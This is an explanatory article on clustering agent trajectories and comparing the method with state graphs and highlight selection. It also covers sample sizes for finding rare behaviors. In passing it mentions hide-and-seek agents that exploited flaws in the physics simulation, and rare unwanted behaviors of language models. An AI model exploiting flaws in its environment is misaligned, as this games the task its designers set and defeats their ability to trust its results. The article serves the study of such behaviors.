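# Clustering agent trajectories to discover distinct strategies and rare behaviors

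## Trajectories, strategies and clusters

Trajectory clustering is a method for summarizing how an artificial agent behaves. An analyst records the agent doing a task many times, runs an algorithm that groups similar recordings, and looks at a few from each group. The aim is to learn what distinct strategies the agent uses and whether it sometimes does something nobody had thought of. Researchers have used the method on game-playing agents, simulated robots, populations of agents that train against one another and, since 2025, the logs of agents built from language models. Alternatives include state graphs, which merge similar situations into the nodes of a diagram, and highlights, which are short clips picked out for viewing.

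Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A small invented game is enough to introduce the terms.

### The guarded goal

Suppose a figure on a grid must reach a goal square that a guard protects. An ally stands in a side room and follows the figure once they meet. The figure can move in four directions or stay still. If it walks into the guard, they fight, and the outcome depends on chance and on whether the ally is there. The game ends when the figure wins the fight and reaches the goal, when it loses the fight, or after 50 steps.

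The figure is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, which here means the positions of the figure, the guard and the ally, and the number of steps left. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. In this game the agent receives +100 for taking the goal, −100 for losing the fight and −1 for every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over one game.

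A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network, and it may give either one action for each state or a probability for every possible action. Training repeatedly updates the network to increase the average return. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training.

One complete game, from a starting state to an end, is an episode. The ordered record of its states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, is a trajectory, and a segment is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as the walk to the side room. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to reinforcement learning, notes that people often use "episode" and "trajectory" for the same thing, but it helps to keep the run apart from the record of it. The same text gives the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular trajectory of $T$ steps:

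$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first factor is the chance of the starting state, the second is the chance that the environment moves to the next state, and the third is the chance that the policy picks the action. The agent determines only the third. The same policy can therefore produce quite different trajectories, for example because the guard started somewhere else or a fight went badly. Inferring an agent's strategies from its trajectories requires accounting for differences the agent didn't cause.

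There are three obvious ways to play. With some convenient odds, they come out like this:

| Way of playing | Steps | Chance of winning the fight | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack directly | 10 | 80% | 50 |
| Fetch the ally, then attack | 30 | 90% | 50 |
| Wait until time runs out | 50 | no fight | −50 |

Whether waiting is pointless depends on how the episode starts. If some episodes begin with a second guard and no ally, and a direct attack then succeeds only 20% of the time, attacking returns −70 on average and waiting is the better choice.

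Real experiments have a similar structure. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses a combat task in the video game StarCraft II, where the agent's force has to destroy an enemy command center. Heavy artillery defends the center in half of the episodes, on average, and terrain may block any of the three lanes that lead to it. Two other defended buildings stand to the sides, and capturing one can bring reinforcements. The best reinforcements come from a building called the Starport, which provides aircraft that no enemy unit in the scenario can shoot down. The agent can therefore attack the center directly, win reinforcements first, or stay put.

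### Equal scores, different behavior

People who train agents mostly watch the reward curve, a plot of average return over the course of training. In the guarded-goal game two training runs could both level off at 50, one by attacking directly and the other by fetching the ally, and the two curves would end at the same height. (Somebody who looked at single episodes would notice, since a direct win is worth 90 and a win with the ally 70. But that is an accident of the step cost. Two equally long routes around opposite sides of a wall would leave no trace in the returns at all.)

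Better training does not remove the ambiguity. As OpenAI points out, several actions may tie for the highest expected return in a state, and an optimal policy may pick any of them. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which a simulated car must merge into a lane where another car is already driving. The reward for merging is 1,000, and the penalty for crashing is also 1,000. The car can soundly merge either by dropping back behind the other car or by speeding up to get in front of it.

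Agents can also behave differently because one is less capable. An agent that gets stuck in a corner on its way to fetch the ally has not found a new strategy. Gajcin and colleagues separate differences in ability from differences in preference. When two policies choose different actions in the same state, the researchers attribute the disagreement to preference only if both policies are confident in their choices, value the current state about equally, and value the states they reach about equally after each has followed its own course for a set number of steps. If one policy's final value is much lower, the disagreement probably reflects ability. The distinction is useful, but the values are each policy's own estimates, so a difference in ability could be counted as one of preference if the weaker policy overestimates its prospects.

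Similar results occur with multiple agents. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues) shows two training runs in which three agents earn similar returns by climbing different hills.

Behavior can also change during training with little sign of it in the reward curve. Omidshafiei and colleagues cite a well-known hide-and-seek experiment in which the agents' behavior changed substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a survival game on a 96-by-96 grid, with food that runs out, water, predators and a need for sleep. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, which the researchers call "fishing". At around 20,000 training iterations, the agents abruptly began to travel farther, make tools far more often and balance food against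 water better. The reward curve only partly reflected these changes. Agents that could see only ahead of them also searched in denser, more local patterns than agents that could see all around, but this difference was not visible in the final scores.

Turnover is even faster at the level of single actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a value for each action and prefer the one with the highest value. They measured the share of states in which the preferred action changes from one training update to the next. This share was about 10% in typical runs on Atari games, and still about 5% late in training, when performance no longer changed. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured answer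 of one.

An agent can change its preferred action in many squares of the grid and still fetch the ally every time, so such changes don't show that the agents switched strategy at every update. But a checkpoint records the policy at only one point in training, and the policy may still be changing even when the reward curve is flat.

### Strategies and repertoires

A strategy is a way of pursuing the task that recurs over many steps and differs recognizably from other ways. The repertoire of an agent, or of a population of agents, is the set of all the strategies it uses.

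Game theorists use "strategy" differently, to mean a complete set of instructions that covers every decision a player might face, which is closer to a policy. *Strategy Extraction in Single-Agent Games* (Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce, 2023) instead defines a strategy as a partial sequence of events that leads to some event of interest. One of its test games resembles the guarded goal: a player in a maze must find a key and get out through a door, and can kill the monsters on the way if it first picks up a weapon. "Collect the sword to kill a monster" and "collect the gun to kill a monster" are both strategies under this definition. They leave out the individual moves between the weapon and the monster, so they are sparser than segments, which keep every step. Sequeira and colleagues distinguish strategy, the overarching objective, from tactics, the concrete actions that serve it under given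 conditions.

The definitions differ in detail, but under all of them except the game theorists', a single policy can contain several strategies. One agent in the StarCraft study is an example. Its designers wrote its policy by hand as six rules in order of priority. The first rule sends the force straight at the command center if the middle lane is open and nobody defends the center. The third sends it to the Starport if it is strong enough to win there, and the last is to do nothing. The rules never change, but across a thousand different starting positions the agent attacks directly in some episodes, fetches aircraft in others and sits still in the rest. The strategy depends on the starting position, so an analyst who records only one starting position may see one strategy and assume it is the only one.

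### What a cluster is

To cluster items, an analyst chooses how to represent each item as a list of numbers (an embedding), how to compute the distance between two lists, and how to group items that are close.

An episode of the guarded-goal game can be described by its length in steps and the number of steps spent in the side room. A direct attack might be (10, 0), a slightly roundabout attack (12, 0), an attack with the ally (30, 4) and an episode of waiting (50, 0). The straight-line distance between the first two attacks is 2, while the episode with the ally is about 20 from both the first attack and the waiting episode. Joining any two episodes closer than 5 gives three groups, which match the three ways of playing. Raising the limit to 25 puts all four episodes in one group, because the episode with the ally is then close enough to the attacks and to the waiting episode to link them.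 Recording only whether the agent took the goal, instead of these two numbers, would make a direct win and a win with the ally identical.

The algorithm made no error in any of these cases. A cluster is its output for one description, one distance and one rule. Someone has to interpret the members of a cluster as sharing a strategy, and that interpretation can be wrong.

*Learning from the Test* (2026), a paper about finding faults in trained agents, illustrates the effect of the grouping rule. Its method builds a tree by starting with every trajectory as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the closest pair until one cluster remains. It then cuts the tree at 10, 20 or 30% of the largest merging distance and treats each remaining cluster as a behavioral pattern. A higher cut allows more merges, so it leaves fewer patterns. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, hundreds of patterns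 remain even at the highest cut, which is probably too many for each to be a distinct strategy.

Interpretations of clusters can also fail when checked against the trajectories. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, repeated an earlier clustering of play in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that has to come up for air. The researchers inspected each cluster and calculated what share of its trajectories showed a given pattern. Refilling oxygen matched one cluster strongly, but the other behaviors remained unclear.

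Interpreting clusters sometimes depends on an assumption about the agent's purpose. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) groups the episodes of a policy that drives a car to a goal, and interprets the groups on the stated assumption that the policy's purpose is to get there as quickly as possible. The assumption is reasonable for this task, and the study also tests a claim about the policy by altering it in one region. With a less familiar agent, the purpose may be what the analyst is trying to find out.

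Even a good clustering can put two different behaviors in one cluster. Sequeira and colleagues got four clusters from 900 episodes of their rule-based agent and interpreted each one by watching replays. They describe one cluster as cautious behavior, in which the units either never leave their starting positions or capture a side building and then stop. "Cautious" is a fair label for both, but in the guarded-goal game these would be waiting and fetching the ally without ever attacking, which an analyst might well want to count separately.

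### Rare and unexpected

Rare behavior and unexpected behavior are easy to confuse. Rare behavior occurs in a small share of the episodes or actions under study. Unexpected behavior is behavior that the analyst had not listed beforehand, however often it occurs.

Suppose the agent in the guarded-goal game learns to lure the guard into the side room, leave it behind the door and walk to the goal. This behavior is unexpected if nobody had thought of it, whether it happens in 2 episodes out of 1,000 or in 600. By contrast, the agent loses one fight in ten when the ally is at its side, but these losses are expected. A standard example of unexpected behavior is the hide-and-seek experiment, in which agents learned to exploit flaws in the physics simulation.

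The difference matters because how often a behavior occurs affects a clustering algorithm's output, but whether the analyst expected it does not. Common behavior that nobody expected will often form a cluster large enough for the analyst to notice and inspect. The second agent in the StarCraft study, which was trained by reinforcement learning, may be an example. Its largest cluster held 535 of 900 episodes (59%), in which the agent usually tried for a side building and then wandered around the middle of the map, apparently to avoid the enemy. This doesn't resemble any of the plans the task was built around, though Sequeira and colleagues do not say whether it surprised them.

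Rare behaviors are harder to identify this way. The same clustering produced one group of just 2 episodes, 0.2% of the total. The researchers rightly judged that two episodes were too few to characterize a common behavior, but they did not describe what the agent did in them. The algorithm had separated those episodes from the other 898, but a person still had to decide whether they were worth examining.

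The analysis has six steps. The analyst collects episodes, describes each one with numbers, groups the descriptions, interprets the groups by looking at their members, tests those interpretations, and looks for behavior that the grouping missed.

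## What state graphs and selected highlights leave out

A state graph condenses all the recorded episodes into one diagram, and highlights reduce them to a few short clips. Either can miss a strategy that is only visible over a whole episode, because a graph counts single steps and a highlight score rates single moments. But they often take less work than clustering, which needs many episodes and somebody to interpret every group, and for some questions they are the better choice.

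### Building a state graph

An analyst builds a state graph from a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. The analyst merges similar states into nodes, then calculates the share of transitions out of each node that lead to each other node. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) assigns each edge the probability $P(s_{t+1}, a \mid s_t)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in a state and arrives in a particular next state.

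Merging is the hard part. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a certain item. Their method first discards any transition in which the current policy would act differently, and sorts the rest by action. Within each group it then looks for features that affect the value of a state, which is the average return from that state onward. The importance of a feature $f$ within a group is

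$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group's states without and with the feature, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of those states. The method repeatedly splits a group in two along its most important feature, and stops when no importance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ in size. Each remaining group becomes a node.

The graph can be much smaller than the set of states it summarizes. Topin and Veloso tested the method on a task in which an agent makes an item out of other items, some of which need components of their own. Each additional item doubles the number of states, and the largest version had more than a billion states. The number of nodes in the graph grew less than proportionally to the number of items.

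The formula tends to leave a rare condition merged with the common case, though, unless the condition has a large effect on the return. If half the states in a group have a feature, the square root is 0.5, and a difference in value of $2\epsilon$ reaches the threshold. If only 2% have it, the square root is 0.14, and the difference has to be about $7\epsilon$.

Merging states by value can also hide a strategy, as reward curves can, because different strategies can have the same value. In the guarded-goal game, attacking directly and fetching the ally are both worth 50 on average. Suppose the agent fetches the ally if there is one and attacks directly otherwise, and both routes begin with a step up. The ally's presence then changes neither the first action nor the value of the starting state, so both situations are merged into one node. The graph branches after that node as if the agent chose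 at random, although the choice depends on whether the ally is present. Topin and Veloso chose value because it is readily available, but their method also accepts other measures of similarity.

### A route through a junction

Suppose an analyst records 100 episodes. In 98 of them, the agent starts at A, passes through junction J and ends at C. In the other 2, it starts at B, passes through J and ends at D.

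A graph of single transitions has a 98% chance of starting at A and a 2% chance of starting at B. Both starts lead to J. From J, 98% of transitions go to C and 2% to D. Multiplying along each route gives the number of episodes the graph predicts:

| Route | Recorded episodes | Predicted per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A-J-C | 98 | 96.04 |
| A-J-D | 0 | 1.96 |
| B-J-C | 0 | 1.96 |
| B-J-D | 2 | 0.04 |

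The graph gives B-J-D a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 episodes, but the recorded rate is once in 50. It also predicts A-J-D and B-J-C, which never occurred. Every count in the graph is correct, but the counts at J do not record whether an episode came from A or B.

Topin and Veloso make a "simplifying Markov assumption" that the next node depends only on the current one. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, they predicted the agent's actions several steps ahead on 100 randomly generated versions of their task, with 1,000 trajectories each. The predictions were consistently correct when each action had only one possible outcome. When outcomes depended partly on chance, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps, but never sharply.

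That is a reasonable result for a summary of typical behavior, but an average over trajectories is a weak check on rare routes. At the junction, the graph predicts C with 98% probability and D with 2%, regardless of where the episode started. This prediction overlaps with the truth by 98% for episodes from A and by 2% for episodes from B. The average overlap across all 100 episodes is still 96%.

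### When the graph is enough

The objection fails when a single memoryless policy acts in a fully observed environment and the analyst merges no states. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so in this case the graph determines the probability of every trajectory.

This follows from the trajectory formula in the first section. *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (2024) describes a move between states as a two-stage process, in which the policy picks an action and the environment responds:

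$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Neither factor depends on anything before $s$. The probability of a route through the states is therefore the probability of its start multiplied by the probabilities of its edges, which is exactly what the graph gives. (The estimates have to be accurate, of course, and if episodes have a time limit that affects the agent's choices, the number of steps left has to be part of the state.)

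Under these conditions, the junction pattern could arise only by chance. If the starting point had no influence on what happens at J, there would be a 1 in 4,950 chance that the two episodes ending at D are the same two that began at B. An analyst who finds such a pattern can be fairly sure that the graph lacks some information the agent used, or that the episodes come from more than one agent.

Merging states may have removed the information. If J stands for both "at the junction with the ally" and "at the junction without the ally", splitting it into two nodes restores the two routes. But the recorded states may never have contained the information. A policy with memory can act at J on something it observed at B, and an agent built from a language model usually has the text of its earlier steps when it chooses the next one. Dividing the recorded states more finely doesn't help in that case,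 unless the analyst adds the history to them.

Pooling episodes from several policies has the same effect. If 98 episodes came from one checkpoint and 2 from another, the pooled graph describes a nonexistent agent that switches between the two policies at every node, even if both are memoryless. Drawing a separate graph for each checkpoint solves this, provided the analyst recorded which checkpoint produced each episode.

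Even a graph that loses nothing can be hard to use. With 15 items, the task in Topin and Veloso's study already has 32,768 states, and a reader would have to multiply probabilities along the edges to learn which routes are common. *Intention-aware policy graphs* points out that the basic graph answers questions about immediate results, but not about behavior over a longer stretch. (Graphs whose nodes are clustered segments keep more of the route in each node.)

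### Scoring highlights

Highlights avoid the need to merge states. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It relies on action values: $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the difference between its highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

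In the guarded-goal game, a wrong move in an open corridor wastes two steps, one going back and one returning, so the state's importance is only 2. In a state next to two guards, with no ally and 10 steps left, an attack succeeds 20% of the time and is worth −61, including the step itself. Waiting until the end is worth −10, so the importance is 51.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept the five clips built around the states with the highest importance scores. Each clip was 40 states long, with 10 states after the important one, and the program left a gap between clips to prevent overlap. Important states are often alike, though, and five clips of the same kind of danger make a poor summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.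 This lets a less important clip stay in the summary if it is different enough from the rest.

Amir and Amir acknowledge two limits of the score. It uses the agent's own action values, so a poorly trained agent may rate the wrong states as important. It also depends on the value of the worst available action, which means little in a task with many actions that no agent would consider. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that the earlier methods for choosing such clips all rely on a discrete set of actions, so they don't directly suit a robot that can turn its wheels by any angle.

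### Rare routes and critical moments

This kind of selection can miss a rare strategy entirely. Suppose a wall stands between the start and the goal, and the routes around it are equally long. The agent passes on the left in 98 episodes and on the right in 2. Every step on either side has an importance of about 2, so any clip of the two guards ranks above any clip of the right-hand route.

The diversity variant doesn't reliably fix this. Once the summary is full, a state from the right-hand route can enter only if it scores higher than the most similar state already there. If the most similar state is a corridor state from the left-hand route, both score 2, so the new state isn't added. Clustering would be more likely to fix this, at least if each episode's description includes the agent's position.

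Highlights also don't show how common a behavior is. Participants in Amir and Amir's experiments sometimes justified their judgment of an agent by one event in a clip, and the researchers concluded that summaries should convey how likely a state is. *I Don't Think So* (2021) argues that two agents' highlights can look similar even if one agent is far better overall, because the agents may act alike in the states that both rate as important.

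The importance score has an advantage over clustering when the behavior of interest lasts only a moment. For example, an episode might have 50 steps, 49 with an importance of 2 and one with an importance of 51. A highlight algorithm would put that one step near the top of its list. But the episode's average importance is about 3, close to the 2 of an uneventful episode, so clustering episodes by average importance would probably group the two together.

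One experiment suggests that an importance score suited to picking out single moments can be a poor way to rank whole episodes. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranked trajectories by their average importance. In LunarLander, one of the tasks it used, an agent has to land a small spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The trajectories were collected throughout training, so they included good and bad attempts. The five that ranked highest on the classic importance score all used the full 1,000 steps, with an average reward of 117. When importance was multiplied by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207.

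The corrected score finds successful landings, but an analyst looking for odd behavior may care more about the meandering flights. Clifford and colleagues also found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, because most of its trajectories were nearly equal in quality. They suggest looking for the few most critical states within one trajectory instead, which would make the method more like selecting highlights.

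### What people learn from summaries

User studies show that a well-chosen summary helps people judge an agent, but they mostly measure something other than the discovery of strategies.

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, chose the one they would want to play for them, and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high with highlights as with clips from the start of play. The odds were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with randomly chosen clips, but that difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents.

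Clips from the start were particularly misleading when the weakest agent was paired with the strongest, so anyone who judges an agent by its first few minutes may misjudge it. The researchers suspect that the strongest agent looked worse because it took more risks early on.

The second experiment, with 48 people, included the diversity variant. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with ordinary highlights as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with diverse highlights. Diverse highlights did significantly better than ordinary ones only when the two agents were hardest to tell apart. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents more accurately with highlights than with random clips, but were no more confident.

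Participants in these experiments judged which agent was more capable. They didn't have to describe how an agent played or notice that it had a second strategy.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, came closer to testing whether people can recognize behavior. They used three agents in a small grid world where the task is to find a key and unlock a door. One agent headed efficiently for its target, one could see only the 3-by-3 area around it, and one acted at random. A language model summarized each agent's behavior from 50 episodes, and the researchers compared these summaries with diverse highlights drawn from 300 episodes.

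Of the 192 participants in the final analysis, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos, they did not do significantly better with either kind of summary for any of the agents. A clip may be unrepresentative, but it shows something the agent did, whereas the texts contained some errors. For an agent in another task, the model wrote that the agent frequently checked for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed the summary accepted that claim.

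State graphs performed less well in a study of teams of agents. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gave 20 people two kinds of summary. One showed a separate graph for each agent, side by side. The other was based on diagrams of the order in which the team completed its tasks. On average, participants answered 3.1 of 6 questions correctly with the separate graphs and 4.25 with the team summaries.

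The researchers think the separate graphs may have misled people, because each agent's most likely sequence of tasks need not belong to the team's most likely plan. This is like the junction problem, except that the graphs lose the link between agents rather than between steps. The team diagrams preserve that link because each covers one complete episode, but participants saw only the three most frequent plans out of 100 episodes, so they would not have seen a rare one. Matching diagrams exactly also stops working as tasks grow. In a simulated rescue mission with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so an analyst would have to group them by similarity.

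### Choosing a tool

No published user study appears to have compared trajectory clustering directly with state graphs or highlights. Researchers have made related comparisons, such as charts with animated clips in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and abstracted trajectories with complete ones in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Clifford and colleagues note that clusters can be hard to interpret, but they did not test their own method against clustering. For now, analysts have to choose a method based on their question and what they have recorded.

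A state graph is useful for seeing what the agent usually does next in a given situation. If the agent follows a single memoryless policy and there are few enough states that none need merging, clustering would add no information, though it might still make the main routes easier to see. Highlights are useful for studying risky or decisive moments, but selecting them requires the agent's action values or some substitute, which plain logs of states and actions don't contain.

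Clustering whole episodes is more useful when a strategy is a particular combination of steps, especially when the policy has memory or the episodes come from several policies. It can also use ideas from the other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the IxDRL framework, which clusters trajectories by "interestingness elements", or measures of an agent's interaction with its environment. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that these measures go beyond the difference between action values.

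An analyst can check whether a state graph is enough by using its edge probabilities to calculate the expected number of episodes for each combination of start and end, then comparing that with the recorded number. In the junction example, the graph predicts 0.04 episodes from B to D, but there were 2. A gap like that is a good reason to look at whole episodes. Agreement is less conclusive, because a route that the agent takes once in a thousand episodes may not appear in the first hundred.

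## Collecting enough episodes

Clustering can only find strategies that occur in the recorded episodes, whatever distance or grouping rule the analyst chooses. Which strategies occur depends on how many episodes there are and which starting states, actions, checkpoints and opponents they cover.

### How many episodes

Suppose a strategy occurs in a share $p$ of all episodes. One episode misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent episodes all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

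$$P(\text{seen}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a strategy occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63% with 1,000 episodes and 95% with 3,000. In general, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ episodes, where $p$ is the fraction of episodes that contain the strategy. Omidshafiei and colleagues collected 100 episodes from each hide-and-seek checkpoint, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a strategy only if it occurs in at least 3% of the checkpoint's episodes.

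One example is rarely enough to recognize a strategy, and many clustering algorithms need several before they form a group. The chance of seeing it at least five times is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For a strategy that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 3,000 episodes give only an 18% chance of five examples. Reaching 95% takes about 9,150.

Observing a very rare behavior can take more episodes than training the agent did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). The typical agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require over 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training.

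The formula assumes that episodes are independent, which fails if many of them share a starting state. Suppose a strategy is possible from only 1% of starting states and appears in 10% of the episodes that begin there, so $p$ is again 1 in 1,000. If each of 1,000 episodes begins from a new random state, the chance of seeing the strategy at least once is 63%. If you instead run 100 episodes from each of ten random states, the chance is under 10%, because the strategy probably isn't possible from any of the ten.

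Repeats still help show how much an agent's behavior varies. If start $i$ leads to a behavior with probability $p_i$, one episode from each start shows it at least once with probability $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) applies this formula to language models, treating queries as starting states. Many queries that seemed safe produced the unwanted behavior with a small probability, often below 1%, which the researchers could detect only by sampling many answers to the same query. They used the highest probabilities among 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method requires defining the behavior first, so it can't forecast one that nobody has thought of.

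### Estimating what is still unseen

The analyst doesn't know $p$ for a strategy that hasn't appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimate gets around this by counting the strategies that have appeared exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them in $n$ episodes, the share of further episodes that will show something new is about

$$\hat{M}_0=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Six such strategies in 1,000 episodes suggest that 0.6% of further episodes, or about one in 170, will show a new strategy.

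To see why, we can remove each episode in turn and check whether its strategy appears in the other 999. For six episodes it doesn't. Any of the 1,000 episodes could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one showed a new strategy was about 0.6%, and the chance for the next one should be similar. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate is unbiased for a sample one item smaller, and that its bias for the full sample shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

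Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to software testing in *STADS*. A testing program fed random inputs to an image library, and Böhme counted the different paths the inputs took through the library's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimated chance was below 1 in a million.

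For large samples, a formula that Böhme takes from ecology puts the number of unseen strategies at about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If six strategies were seen once and three were seen twice, the estimate is that about six more remain unseen.

All this assumes independent episodes from a source that doesn't change. Böhme's testing program broke that assumption by choosing new inputs based on what earlier ones had found. The estimates mostly held up, but a related forecast was too low. Ten minutes into a run, it predicted that the inputs would reach 71.7% of the library's statements within five more minutes, and they reached 83.3%. The estimate also covers only behavior that the collection process can produce. If no episode starts with a second guard, the guarded-goal sample doesn't show what the agent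 does then.

Small counts make the estimate imprecise, since another 1,000 episodes could easily produce three singletons or nine. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at about $0.6/n$, which is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 episodes. The error should be much smaller with only six singletons. Even a small error can be large relative to the true value, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this for every distribution. The estimate is zero if no strategy occurs exactly once, even though 1,000 episodes have a 90% chance of missing a strategy that occurs once in 10,000.

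Rare strategies that appear in a sample tend to look more common than they are. Lee and Böhme show that the average observed frequency of an item, counting only samples that contain it, is $p/(1-(1-p)^n)$, where $p$ is its true frequency and $n$ is the sample size. If a strategy occurs once in 10,000 episodes, its average observed frequency in samples of 1,000 that contain it is about ten times its true frequency.

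The estimate also depends on how the analyst grouped the episodes. Merging two singletons into a larger cluster lowers it without any new data, and splitting groups more finely raises it. Treating each of the 100 different diagrams from the rescue mission as a separate strategy would give an estimate of 100%. A report therefore needs to state the grouping rule with the estimate, and it's worth computing the estimate under several rules.

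### Starting states

Natural starting states are the ones the agent meets in normal use, in their usual proportions. They are the obvious choice for measuring how often the agent uses each strategy, but they provide few examples for studying its behavior in rare situations. If a second guard appears in only 2% of episodes, for example, 1,000 natural episodes contain about 20 with one.

Spreading the starting points of episodes evenly captures more unusual situations. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue for this when nobody knows where an agent fails, since an agent may succeed at a hard version of a task and fail at an easier one. Their method places each new start as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If the earlier starts lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes to 1, which is 0.3 from its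 nearest neighbor, while the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7 is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbors.

The method reduced the amount of testing needed by more than half compared with random starts. Even spacing doesn't fully explain this reduction, because the method also favors tasks that people would expect to be difficult. Lin and colleagues found that this preference helped with failures that filled whole blocks of the space of starts, while even spacing helped with failures at isolated points.

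A regular grid of starting states, like the one in the Mountain Car study described later, is practical when two or three numbers describe each state, but it quickly becomes impossible with more. The starting posture of one simulated humanoid has 47 numbers, and ten values for each would make $10^{47}$ starts. Evenly spread starts can also include situations that never arise in use, so the analyst may spend time interpreting strategies that don't matter.

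### Sampled or average actions

When a policy gives probabilities for its actions, the analyst can either sample each action from those probabilities or always take the average action (for discrete choices, the most probable one).

Taking the policy's average action removes chance deviations, which can separate episodes that share a strategy. For example, an agent may occasionally step sideways on its way to the goal only because its policy still contains some randomness from training. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) also fixed the simulator's randomness, so each start produced exactly one trajectory and needed no repeats. *Learning from the Test* also assumes a deterministic agent and environment.

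An agent's deviations from its most probable action may be a distinct strategy. If chance decides which way the agent goes around a wall, always taking the most probable action removes the rarer route from the data, however many episodes the analyst records. Taking the average action can be worse. If a policy steers sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half, its average action is to drive straight ahead, which the policy may never choose.

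For most purposes, the agent should act in the recordings as it will act in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies that always choose the same action in a given state usually explore through noise added during training. That noise isn't part of the policy, so there is a good case for switching it off when recording. If the agent will choose its actions at random in use, the analyst should record it that way, and can also run it from the same starting states with average actions to see which differences disappear.

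### Checkpoints and opponents

Episodes from many checkpoints show when strategies appear and disappear, and they may include strategies that the final policy has lost. Omidshafiei and colleagues saved trajectories at regular intervals during training for this reason. They list the storage this requires as a limitation, and suggest saving new trajectories only when behavior doesn't fit the known clusters. But that would make familiar behavior look rarer than it is.

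Episodes recorded during training can give a misleading picture of the final agent. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran 4,547 starts from a parking agent's training log with the final policy. In the reruns, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 recorded successes became failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A training log takes little extra work to collect and can suggest what to look for, but it doesn't replace new episodes from the final policy.

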